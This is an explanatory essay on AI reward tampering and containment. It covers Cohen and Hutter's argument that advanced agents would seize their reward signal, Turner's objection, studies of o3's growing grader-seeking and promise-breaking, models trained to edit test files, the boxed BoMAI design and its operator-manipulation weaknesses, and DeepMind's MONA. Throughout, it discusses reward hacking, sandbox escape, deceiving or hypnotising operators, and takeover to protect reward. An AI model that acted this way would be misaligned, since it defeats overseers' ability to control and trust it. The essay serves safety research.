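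A household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces a perfect score. People can see that this reward is fake, but with no other information, the robot can't rule out that it is real and the reward for baking cakes is fake.

Some part of the reward path therefore has to be trustworthy, and the agent can't tell which part from its rewards alone. All the paper's positive results assume a limit on how many states can be corrupt. The designers may also guarantee that some states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory that built it. Isolation is one way to make such a guarantee true, so these models give designers a good reason to isolate an agent, even though they also show why isolation can't solve the whole problem.

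### Influence without control

A natural reply to the four-step argument is that influence isn't control. Students influence their marks by writing exam answers, but few can get into the office where the marks are kept. Everitt and colleagues are similarly cautious with the diagrams they use to analyse tampering, in which arrows run from causes to possible effects. A path of arrows from an action to a reward shows that the action can affect the reward, but not that it will, so they use the diagrams only to rule out an incentive to tamper, not to prove that one exists.

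The reply is correct, and it greatly limits what the argument proves. The reward has to respond to the agent's work, but the four steps don't require the agent to have access to the grader's code or the stored number. Whether an agent with such access would use it is a separate question. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* gives a formal argument that a sufficiently advanced agent would.

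Kumar and colleagues judge how easily influence becomes control by how much the things that produce the reward overlap with the things the agent has to handle to do its job. In most simulated games there is no overlap, because the reward channel is separate from the game world. Robots, too, often work in a different place from the computers that calculate their rewards. Kumar and colleagues consider the feedback in many such systems secure, and think careful design may sometimes make it secure in others.

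At the other extreme, they imagine an AI that manages a country's economy and gets its reward from official statistics. It might find ways to change how surveys count the unemployed, so that unemployment falls only on paper. Walling off the computer that adds up the statistics wouldn't help, because the surveys take place in the economy the AI is supposed to manage.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* has a simpler example, in which a human observer rewards an AI when there is an apricot on a plate. The AI might seize the reward button or tamper with the wiring between the button and itself. A locked room around the button and wiring could prevent both. The room would not stop the AI from fooling the observer with cheap fake apricots, because the fakes go on the plate, where real apricots are supposed to go.

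Influence can also turn into control as the agent improves. Bengio and colleagues compare the AI to a bear cub that learns tricks to earn fish. The adult bear can take the fish by force, and nobody knows whether a cage built for the cub will hold it. The comparison is fair for barriers with undiscovered flaws, since a more capable agent is more likely to find them. It is less convincing where no route exists, because greater intelligence doesn't create a connection to an isolated machine, although it may help the agent persuade a person to make one.

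### Narrow paths and verified graders

Designers could also make the path too narrow to exploit. With two bits, an agent can choose among only four answers, and the designers can run all four through the grader in advance. The agent might still earn an undeserved mark by guessing, but it couldn't take over the grader. A patch of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, could be any of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, which is too many to test.

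Narrowing the path therefore works for multiple-choice answers, as in low-bandwidth oracles, but not for software. It also matters whether the grader remembers earlier attempts. Designers can restore a grading program from a clean copy after every attempt so that small influences don't build up, but they can't do that with a person. Someone who reads 20 bits a day from an AI has read 7,300 bits after a year, which is more than 900 characters.

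A verified grader avoids the limit on length. Suppose a program checks mathematical proofs line by line, treats each line purely as data and rejects anything that isn't a valid step. If engineers can prove that it does this for every possible input, no submission can take it over, however long or cleverly written. The causal path remains, but an agent can get a pass through it only by submitting a valid proof.

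Coding tasks don't fit this pattern so well. The grader has to run a program to test it, which means executing instructions the agent wrote. Isolating the test run therefore matters as much as isolating the agent. A proof about the grader also doesn't cover the message that carries its result or the memory that stores it. And a checker can't distinguish solving a task from retrieving the answer key unless the reward takes account of the difference, as *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026) points out.

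Only part of the four-step argument survives these replies, and it doesn't show that every controller is at its agent's mercy. A box can, in principle, protect the grader's files, the stored reward and the off switch, because the reward stays informative even when the agent has no access to them. But it can't shield the grader from the work it has to judge, and how dangerous that exposure is depends on the grader. It may be harmless if the grader is a verified program that reads proofs. If the grader runs the agent's code, a second barrier is needed. If the grader is a person, nobody can prove that they will respond only to the quality of the work.

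## Would an agent cut off from its reward try to reach it?

A flaw in the isolation around the reward path does no harm unless an agent exploits it. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to, given a handful of assumptions. Isolation makes one of those assumptions less likely to hold. The main objection is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned reward in the past, but doesn't necessarily make an AI want reward. An AI that has never tampered successfully may therefore have no inclination to try.

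### The box and the camera

The argument starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the number is always right. A camera reads the display, a program turns the picture into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. This case is unusually easy because the box measures exactly what people want, so nobody has to worry about choosing a bad goal.

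The agent still has to work out from experience what its reward depends on. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen describes two hypotheses it could form:

reward = the number on the box

reward = the number the camera sees

Both explanations fit the agent's past rewards equally well. Further ordinary experience won't distinguish them either, because the two numbers match as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

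An agent could test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that puts a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees. The reward was bound to match the paper, because the agent is sent whatever number the camera reads. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne write more generally that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the message is the reward and the referent is the state of the world that people wanted the reward to report.

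One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding up the paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to tell it, such as pressing a button. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. That hypothesis again fits all the evidence, although it is more complicated than the earlier one. Cohen thought it worth investigating whether designers could make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it.

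### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen goes through what has to be true for this to end badly:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of finding out which hypothesis is right.
3. It has no overwhelming built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
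5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some course of action would let it take over the world, and with it the source of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents, in this case people, if winning is possible.

Cohen thinks the agent would seek world domination to protect its control of the camera. If people caught it holding a card in front of the lens, they would switch it off, and it would lose all its later reward. It therefore does better to wait until nobody can stop it. After that, it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, and using energy doesn't reduce its reward. The other host objected that the agent could more easily change a number in its own memory. Cohen agreed, but said the agent would still have to stop people from changing it back.

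Whether the assumption about bias holds depends heavily on the task. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than a theory involving planet Earth and a computer that scores the games, so Cohen expects the program never to consider the second idea. A coding agent, however, already has to understand files, programs and tests to do its job, and if it is a language model, it has also read about how people train AI. The idea that its reward comes from a grading program therefore adds almost nothing to what it already knows.

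Another part of the argument fits language models less well. A coding model's input usually doesn't include its reward, so the model can't run the paper experiment during a task. But training can have a similar effect. If the model edits the tests in one of eight attempts and passes, training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model was deliberately experimenting.

### What a wall does to the argument

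Boxing an agent could invalidate the assumption that its actions are rich enough. If the agent can do very little, perhaps no sequence of actions gets it to the camera.

When a host suggested tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage, Cohen said that tampering was "already quite hard in my model". His argument assumes that a way to reach the wires exists and that the agent is clever enough to find it. Making tampering harder therefore doesn't answer the argument, but making it impossible would. Cohen considers the usual AI box a poor candidate for this because the AI talks to someone outside, which leaves a massive hole in the box. He thinks a secure box is probably possible if that person is sealed in with the AI and the agent cares only about reward from before the door opens.

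He is also sceptical about using other AIs as guards. If the guards are reward-maximisers themselves, the stronger agent can offer to run a program that gives all of them maximum reward forever, and they have no reason to refuse. This is a good argument against guards of that kind, but it doesn't apply to a firewall or a fixed monitoring program, which has no reward to increase.

Cohen's takeover argument is mainly about danger to the world, but an agent may need much less than a takeover to get at its reward. If the tests that determine its reward are in its sandbox, it only has to edit one file. Cohen doubts that moderately advanced agents would tamper, because people would shut them off for doing anything that looked bad. That threat deters an agent that cares about reward next year, but it has little effect on one whose reward is settled at the end of a coding task if people only discover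 the edited file a week later.

### When an attempt pays

Whether such an agent should try comes down to some arithmetic. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and an attempt at tampering takes up 10 of them. If the attempt succeeds, the agent gets a reward of 1 on each of the other 90 steps. If it fails, the agent gets nothing. Honest work would pay h on each of the 100 steps. If p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, tampering has the higher expected reward when

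90p > 100h, or p > 100h / 90

When honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step, trying to reach the reward signal is worthwhile for the agent only if its chance of success is above 80/90, or about 89%. When the task is nearly impossible and honest work yields only 0.05 per step, that threshold falls to 5/90, or about 6%.

A sandbox lowers the chance that tampering will succeed, but a harder task lowers the chance of success an agent needs for tampering to be worthwhile. A sandbox that leaves a one-in-ten chance of getting through could deter an agent with a manageable task but not one with a hopeless task. Developers can therefore make tampering worthwhile by giving their agents harder problems, without changing the sandbox. The OpenAI agents that left their sandboxes in July 2026 were stuck on their tasks.

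A lot also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose the agent can simply go back to honest work for the remaining 90 steps. Tampering is then worthwhile when

90p + 90h(1 − p) > 100h, or p > 10h / (90 × (1 − h))

and the thresholds fall sharply:

| Honest work pays | A failed attempt ends all reward | The agent can go back to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 a step | 89% | 44% |
| 0.05 a step | 6% | 0.6% |

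So a barrier that detects an attempt to get through and ends the episode with a score of zero deters an agent far more than one that only blocks it. But the score has to be zero. If training ignores the attempt, as Huawei's system does after a crash, it does nothing to discourage the next one.

Shorter episodes also help. In 20 steps, honest work at 0.8 per step yields a reward of 16, while even a tampering attempt certain to succeed yields only 10. With these numbers, honest work yields more in any episode shorter than 50 steps. Cohen makes the same point about myopic agents, for which an experiment uses up more of the time they care about. But on the nearly impossible task, the episode would have to be shorter than 11 steps, which hardly leaves time for the attempt.

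Whether the agent tries depends on its own estimate of p, the probability that an attempt would succeed. The agent will still try to get past a perfect barrier if it thinks the barrier is weak, but every attempt will fail.

### Turner's objection

All of this assumes that the agent works out which option has the most expected reward and takes it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems generally won't do that. Turner defended the claim in a later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*.

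Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something the agent enjoys. In training, reward is a number used only to change the agent, and it strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing facts about rubbish and bins at that moment, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button changes it, but Turner sees no reason why it would then grab the button, since nothing has ever strengthened a tendency to do so. A robot that cared about tidying up might even avoid the button, because pressing it could make the robot care about buttons.

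This is easy to see in the kind of training that companies use for coding models. Roughly,

change to the model = average over attempts of (advantage × the direction that makes that attempt more likely)

Training averages over only the attempts that took place, so if the sandbox stops every attempt at tampering, there is no successful tampering for training to strengthen.

The strongest case for isolation is that a wall may stop an AI from ever becoming one that tampers, as well as lowering the chance that tampering works. Training can even discourage failed attempts. If seven of eight attempts at a task pass honestly and the eighth spends its time trying to get through the sandbox wall and scores 0, the eighth gets an advantage of about −2.6. In the LessWrong post *Is keeping AI "in the box" during training enough?*, tgb (2021) asked why a finished system would ever try to break out if attempts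 never worked in training and reduced its reward.

This protection is weakest on the hardest tasks. If no attempt solves the task, all eight score 0, including the one that tried to get past the barrier. Every advantage is then zero, so training does nothing to discourage trying to get past it.

### Planning beyond experience

Another user, Charlie Steiner, gave the best answer to tgb. An AI that trains on hard problems may learn a general model of the world because it is useful, and can then use that model to make plans it has never tried. Steiner compares this to human intelligence, which evolved because it helped people reproduce in hunter-gatherer groups, but which people later used to invent condoms. Donald Hobson added that a system's rewards in training depend only on what it does during training. A system that never tampers and one that tampers only when the wall is down behave the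 same way behind a good wall, so they get the same rewards.

These replies were about AIs that break out after training, but they also apply to an AI trying to reach its reward. An AI penalized for failed attempts might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to check whether it can get past the barrier before trying.

Turner points out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people don't make that their main aim, so selecting an AI for high reward needn't produce an AI that aims at reward. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on what has really happened. Sperm banks, for instance, haven't existed long enough to shape human desires. But a learning algorithm with a model of the world can generate situations and train on those. If it simulates getting past the barrier and the model predicts a high reward, it can reinforce that plan before any agent has carried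 it out.

Turner's 2022 essay focused on simpler algorithms, which adjust a system's behaviour directly from its rewards. Turner expected similar conclusions for algorithms that use a model of the world, but thought AIXI, an idealised planner, would probably maximise reward. Turner suggested that the deciding factor is probably how much of a system's computation goes into searching for plans while it runs.

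By that measure, language models are somewhere in between. Companies train them with the simpler algorithms, but the models reason at length before they act, and that reasoning can include plans they have never tried.

Cohen has another reply, which doesn't depend on the algorithm. An agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games has to find out what counts as success in each one, and it can do so only by observing something, such as the score. Cohen suggests dropping the word "reward" and saying that the agent treats some observation as evidence about its goal. That observation has a physical source, which the agent may be able to interfere with. The argument works well for agents that have to discover their goals. It is weaker for a coding agent that gets its goal in a written instruction, although it too often has to guess what the tests will check.

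Turner has since given up the essay's assumption that a system early in training wouldn't know about reward, and so would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers it more likely than in 2022 that an AI will aim directly at reward, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one that does. To prove that prediction wrong, a system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and reliably choose reward over finishing the task when it could have only one.

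### Do trained models think about their graders?

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked for such thoughts in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They studied versions saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the model's scenario. During this training, metagaming increased on tests of both ability and alignment, and the model searched its surroundings for a grader more often. In one scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase.

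The same researchers saw very little successful reward hacking in training over this period. That counts against the hope that an AI will ignore its grader if cheating never works. However, thinking about the grader can also help a model earn reward honestly, for instance by getting it to handle a case that a hidden test might cover. A model can therefore become more interested in graders even if it is perfectly isolated from them, without being interested in tampering.

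What a model writes about its grader may also have little to do with what it goes on to do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The measure was

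grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

The gap is positive when a model follows the grader and negative when it follows the users. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a made-up EU law. They ran these comparisons at four points in o3's training, with 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps changed much less when the researchers set users, leadership and the law against each other, so later versions weren't just more obedient to anyone they had read about.

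A later experiment gave the choice consequences. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

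Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to pass by editing the test files. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, against 2 for the original. The invented documents didn't mention test files, so practice at one form of tampering seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. This supports isolating the grader during training, even if it won't be isolated later.

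The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have had unintended effects on the models. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning only builds habits related to the task itself. There is also some evidence against that idea from Anthropic's models. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of unstated grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

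Safety training had mixed effects on o3. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, the training cut metagaming from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and bad behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the first scenario or just stopped writing about it.

### What such a model would reach for

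An agent can seek a grader's approval without trying to seize the reward signal. In the promise experiment, the late version did what it predicted the grader would reward and did not interfere with the grader. That doesn't meet Turner's test, which requires an attempt to influence the signal itself.

Commenters under Turner's later post distinguish between weak and true reward-optimisers. A weak one does whatever would make the original reward function give a high score, while a true one would overwrite the number in the computer's memory if it got the chance. One commenter thinks o3 is at most the weak kind, because it tries to "solve the task", in a sense that can include doctoring the test code, but wouldn't short-circuit its reward. Another doubts that a model could stumble on a way to overwrite its reward in a company's training system, and if it never did, training couldn't reinforce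 the behaviour. A third finds the true kind quite plausible and points out that people get addicted to drugs.

If the weak kind is more common, agents will mostly target the code, the logs and the tests, and less often the stored number, which is the easiest part of the reward path to isolate.

It is also unclear why the late version of o3 tried to satisfy its grader. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, researchers gave it an instruction and a hint that the grader would reward something else. It followed the hint more often than an early version or the finished o3 did, even when the hint was written in a deliberately unreadable programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even after being told that people would review its reasoning, having concluded that the warning was a bluff.

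Some readers took this as a sign that the model only wanted reward within the current episode, since a schemer with long-term plans would have hidden its interest in reward. One of the researchers replied in the comments that "we can't tell what it is". A model might want a high score for its own sake, or because a high score keeps further training from changing some other goal it has. A secure reward path removes the first kind of model's reason to break out of the sandbox. The second kind could leave the reward alone throughout training and still have a reason to get out.

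## Can a box be built so that reaching outside it earns nothing?

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a possible exception to the argument about the camera that Cohen and Hutter published three years later. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner that gets all the reward it is designed to maximize before its actions can affect the outside world, so escaping would earn it nothing. This protects well against plans that involve the outside world, but much less against plans that involve the person who gives the reward, who is locked in with the AI.

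### A locked room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types text back and enters a reward between 0 and 1. Both texts have a maximum length. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs an operating system mathematically proved to work as specified.

The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is shut. When the operator presses a button to open it, the episode ends early. The AI gets a reward of 0 and a blank observation for every remaining step, and then the door opens. Episodes also have a time limit. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

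The operator is there to give rewards, not to act as a guard. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write one that can judge, say, a research proposal.

Cohen and colleagues also sketch a design for the room that they think a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. If the pressure rises in either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, killing the operator. They consider the operator's job less risky than a coal miner's. They also examine whether the operator could signal to someone outside by blocking neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

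Most of this design protects the outside world, but the glass also protects the reward. The computer is in the concrete wall, out of the operator's reach, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. The AI therefore can't talk the operator into opening the machine and changing the stored reward during the episode.

### What opening the door costs

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward it expects over the rest of the current episode:

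value at step j = E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ]

where m is the number of steps in the episode. Rewards from later episodes don't count.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.7 at each. The total is 7. If the door opens after step five, the total is

5 × 0.7 + 5 × 0 = 3.5

whatever happens outside. The AI might have persuaded the operator to go out and put it in charge of every computer on Earth, but its reward for the episode would still be 3.5. The long run of perfect rewards that makes a takeover attractive in the camera argument would fall in later episodes, which BoMAI ignores.

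Cohen and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram, which comes down to two chains:

during an episode: action → room → reward

between episodes: room → outside world → room in the next episode

An action can affect the outside world, and the outside world can affect later rewards, but an action cannot affect rewards in the same episode through the outside world.

A coding agent's work often leaves its sandbox before a grader scores it, so anything the agent planted in the code can still affect its reward. To copy BoMAI, a company would have to determine the reward before any effect of the agent's work left the sealed area. The grader would have to be inside that area, where the agent's work could reach it.

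Losing reward when the door opens can also make the AI dishonest. Cohen described an early version of the design in an online post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. In response, Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the AI truthfully says yes, the operator leaves. In the ten-step example, the AI would lose 6.3 in later reward by saying yes at step one, so it does better to say no. Cohen accepted that the design suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room.

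### A reward stored in silicon

Cohen and colleagues found a more serious flaw in their own design. The rewards for an episode are supposed to be final by the time the door opens, but they are numbers in a computer's memory, and someone could change them later.

This is the problem of the box and the camera again, with a memory cell in place of the camera. BoMAI could form either of two hypotheses:

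reward = the number the operator enters

reward = the number the computer ends up storing

If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything BoMAI has observed. Under the second, BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process outside the box that later overwrites the episode's record with perfect scores. BoMAI would then expect a total of 10 instead of 7, and opening the door wouldn't reduce that total.

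Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee a well-behaved agent. The diagram shows how the reward is actually produced, but the agent acts on its beliefs about how it is produced.

### Penalising memory

Their remedy is to bias BoMAI against the second hypothesis from the start. BoMAI considers a huge set of world-models, which are programs that take its actions as input and predict its observations and rewards. Each program has two strips of memory. One has a fixed length of ℓ cells and is available during an episode. The other is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes, when it can't output predictions.

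Before seeing any evidence, BoMAI gives each program a weight proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

so programs that need a lot of memory during an episode start with less weight.

A program that predicts the number the operator enters only has to model the room during the episode and can model the rest of the world afterward. One that predicts a number someone outside will alter must work out what happens outside before it outputs the reward, so it has to fit both the room and the relevant part of the outside world into the short strip.

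Suppose that takes 20 extra cells. The second program then starts with about a millionth of the first's weight if β = ½, and 10⁻²⁰ of it if β = 0.1. Further evidence won't change the ratio as long as the two programs make the same predictions about what BoMAI later observes. Because BoMAI plans with only its most probable world-model, the second most probable one doesn't affect what it does.

The memory penalty is meant to give BoMAI the built-in bias that Cohen's later argument about the camera assumes an agent lacks. BoMAI's safety therefore depends both on a secure box and on the agent preferring explanations of its reward in which the box limits what can affect that reward.

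Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, tightened the penalty. A program can store information in its internal states as well as on its strips of memory, and doubling the number of states is worth one extra cell. They therefore measure the memory a program can use during an episode as

Space = ℓ + log₂ S

where S is the number of states. The new weight is proportional to

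β^Space / (S² × N)

where N is the number of programs with S states. The division keeps BoMAI's initial uncertainty finite, which the proofs about its learning require.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if what it treats as reward doesn't depend on events outside the box that the agent's actions in the same episode caused. The model that treats the number the operator enters as reward is benign, unlike the one that uses a number someone outside might alter.

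They then need an assumption linking benignity to memory. Let μ be the true world-model. The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for a small enough error ε, any world-model ν that predicts the results of BoMAI's behaviour to within ε and isn't benign has

Space(ν) > Space(μ)

In other words, an accurate model that also tracks the outside world during the episode always needs more memory than the true one, which doesn't have to. From this they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem. If ν̂ᵢ is the world-model BoMAI uses in episode i, then

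lim(β→0) P(there is an i₀ such that ν̂ᵢ is benign for every i > i₀) = 1

So by making β small enough, the designers can make it as likely as they want that BoMAI's world-model eventually becomes benign and stays that way. The proof has three steps:

1. With enough experience, BoMAI's most probable world-model predicts the results of its own behaviour to within ε.
2. If β is small enough, that model very probably ends up needing no more memory than the true one.
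3. By the assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The model in use doesn't, so it must be benign.

A separate set of theorems is about ability. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and BoMAI learns from watching the results. It asks for the mentor more often when it expects to learn more:

chance of asking = min(1, η × expected information gain)

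where η is a constant. This chance falls towards zero over time, and BoMAI ends up earning at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues suspect it would do vastly better, but haven't proved that. In the comments on his post, Cohen explained why the AI doesn't explore by itself. With the cleverer methods he had considered, "the agent has to try killing everyone just to check" whether that is a strange way to get reward.

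### How much the theorem guarantees

The theorem puts no upper limit on i₀, the episode after which BoMAI is safe. A smaller β raises the chance of eventual safety but may lengthen the wait. The true world-model also needs a lot of memory, so a harsh penalty gives it a low starting weight compared with cruder models, and it needs more evidence to overtake them.

A guarantee of this kind can be of little use in practice, as the post's first version of the design shows. That version penalised world-models for being slow rather than for using a lot of memory. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that a program could avoid the penalty by computing its predictions in advance and storing them in a table. He estimated that the penalty would start to matter only after a number of episodes far too large to write down. The limit theorem was still true, but Cohen conceded the problem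 and later replaced the penalty.

Christiano also doubted that the theorem needed the penalty. He argued that if BoMAI acted on a false belief about its memory, the result would contradict the belief, and BoMAI would give it less probability. This could happen only finitely many times, so BoMAI would eventually stop even without the penalty. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous attempts. That is the right aim, since one successful attempt might be enough to cause harm, but the published theorem still covers only what happens after i₀.

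For the time before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that opening the door early ends its reward, and that the mentor can make sure it learns this. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, but it doesn't fit a language model, which is trained on text about the outside world before it gets its first reward.

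The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared the size of ten simulated tasks on a public leaderboard with the size of the smallest neural network that had scored above the median on each. Larger tasks tended to need larger networks, but difficulty matters as well as size. Two of the tasks, one a harder version of the other, each describe the situation with 24 numbers, yet the network for the easier one was 400 units wide and the network for the harder one was 1,600. Several of the networks also choose actions rather than predict the world. Cohen and colleagues say the comparison doesn't settle the matter, and they suggest testing whether a model needs more memory when its environment strictly contains another one, which is closer to what they assume.

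Nobody could run BoMAI, because one of its world-models has to match the real world exactly. The computer would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope designers can apply the idea to practical systems, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, built on older theory about games.

The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues mention this in passing, since every result in computer science assumes it, but it matters more than usual here because the reward is stored on that computer. The theorem covers what BoMAI will come to believe about its reward, not whether the stored number is physically secure.

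### The operator is still in the room

Even if everything works as planned, BoMAI can still gain reward by working on the operator. Suppose it spends two steps of the ten-step episode winning the operator over, at the usual 0.7 each, and then gets a perfect score for the other eight:

2 × 0.7 + 8 × 1 = 9.4

That is more than the 7 it would get for honest work, and the door stays shut throughout. Neither the walls nor the memory penalty discourages this. BoMAI is also rewarded for answers that convince the operator, and those are the correct answers only if the operator can tell which answers are correct.

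Dai asked whether BoMAI would hack the operator's mind if it could, and Cohen agreed that the design guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator. Dai thought there was a more than 90% chance that, with long enough episodes and answers, the AI's best strategy would be something like hypnosis. The manipulation could also be milder, such as persuading the operator to adopt a philosophy that calls for being very generous to AIs.

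Cohen and colleagues reply that an AI with no ambitions outside the box isn't dangerous to the world even if it deceives its operator, so people can keep adjusting the setup until it works. If a convincing answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go in and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. Dai objected that this argument would also be designed to convince, so the team would need an argument against it too, and the number of lines of argument to check would grow exponentially. Cohen accepted this but expected operators to get better at spotting bad reasoning.

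The two also disagreed about how harmful such deception would be. Dai worried that an operator might leave the room with a bad but extremely persuasive idea and spread it, and that repeatedly patching the design would give the AI more chances to come up with one. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely because the AI would have no reason to aim for it. That is a fair reply about the outside world, but it doesn't apply to the reward, which the AI does have a reason to aim for.

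BoMAI could also try to influence the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the box unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think such threats would not be credible, because the AI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and the operator can choose to do nothing. This argument holds if the operator knows this and stays calm enough to remember it.

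The 2021 paper adds two variants meant to produce correct answers instead of merely convincing ones. The first puts two AIs in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate is over. In the second, the operator reads what the AI has written and then estimates the probability p of some event. The AI's score is

log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p) if it doesn't

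If the operator gives an event an 80% chance, the AI scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, so the AI does best by making the operator better informed. The AI treats the record of what happened as something it can't influence, so it has no reason to rig it. This second variant deals with deception more directly than anything else in the design, because the score depends on events outside the box rather than on the operator's opinion of the AI. Cohen and colleagues say it still needs the box, though. Without one, the AI could gain by replacing the operator with something better at forecasting.

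### Counting only the next step

Persuading the operator takes preparation, since the early messages bring reward only later. Dai suggested limiting the number and length of the messages. In the extreme case, an agent that counts only the reward for its current step has no reason to prepare anything.

Such an agent sounds useless for long projects. Yudkowsky made a similar objection in a comment on *a positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic ai*, a post that presented myopic systems as somewhat promising. Designing a complicated machine requires thinking about what it will do long after it is built, so the system as a whole has to look ahead, even if no single component does. This is a strong objection to the idea that a myopic AI won't contain any far-sighted reasoning, but it is weaker against BoMAI, which can reason about the distant future but gets no reward for what happens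 then.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, get the foresight from an overseer instead. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. After each action, the overseer estimates how useful it will be later, and this approval counts as part of the reward. For an action at step i of an episode with T steps,

ordinary training maximises rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

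MONA maximises rᵢ + approvalᵢ

MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, none of which works alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence them all.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, got a programming problem in plain English. It wrote ten tests, which another model marked for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote code and was scored on how many of its own tests the code passed. It could cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial.

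Suppose a model writes tests and then writes code that is scored on them. Thorough tests and trivial tests both get 0.9 for correctness, but the code then gets 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the trivial tests by 1.9 to 1.4. MONA trains the test-writing step on the correctness score alone, which is 0.9 in both cases, so it doesn't favour the trivial tests.

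Across ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced high scores on the model's own tests but poor code, as measured by a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards and produced lower scores but better code.

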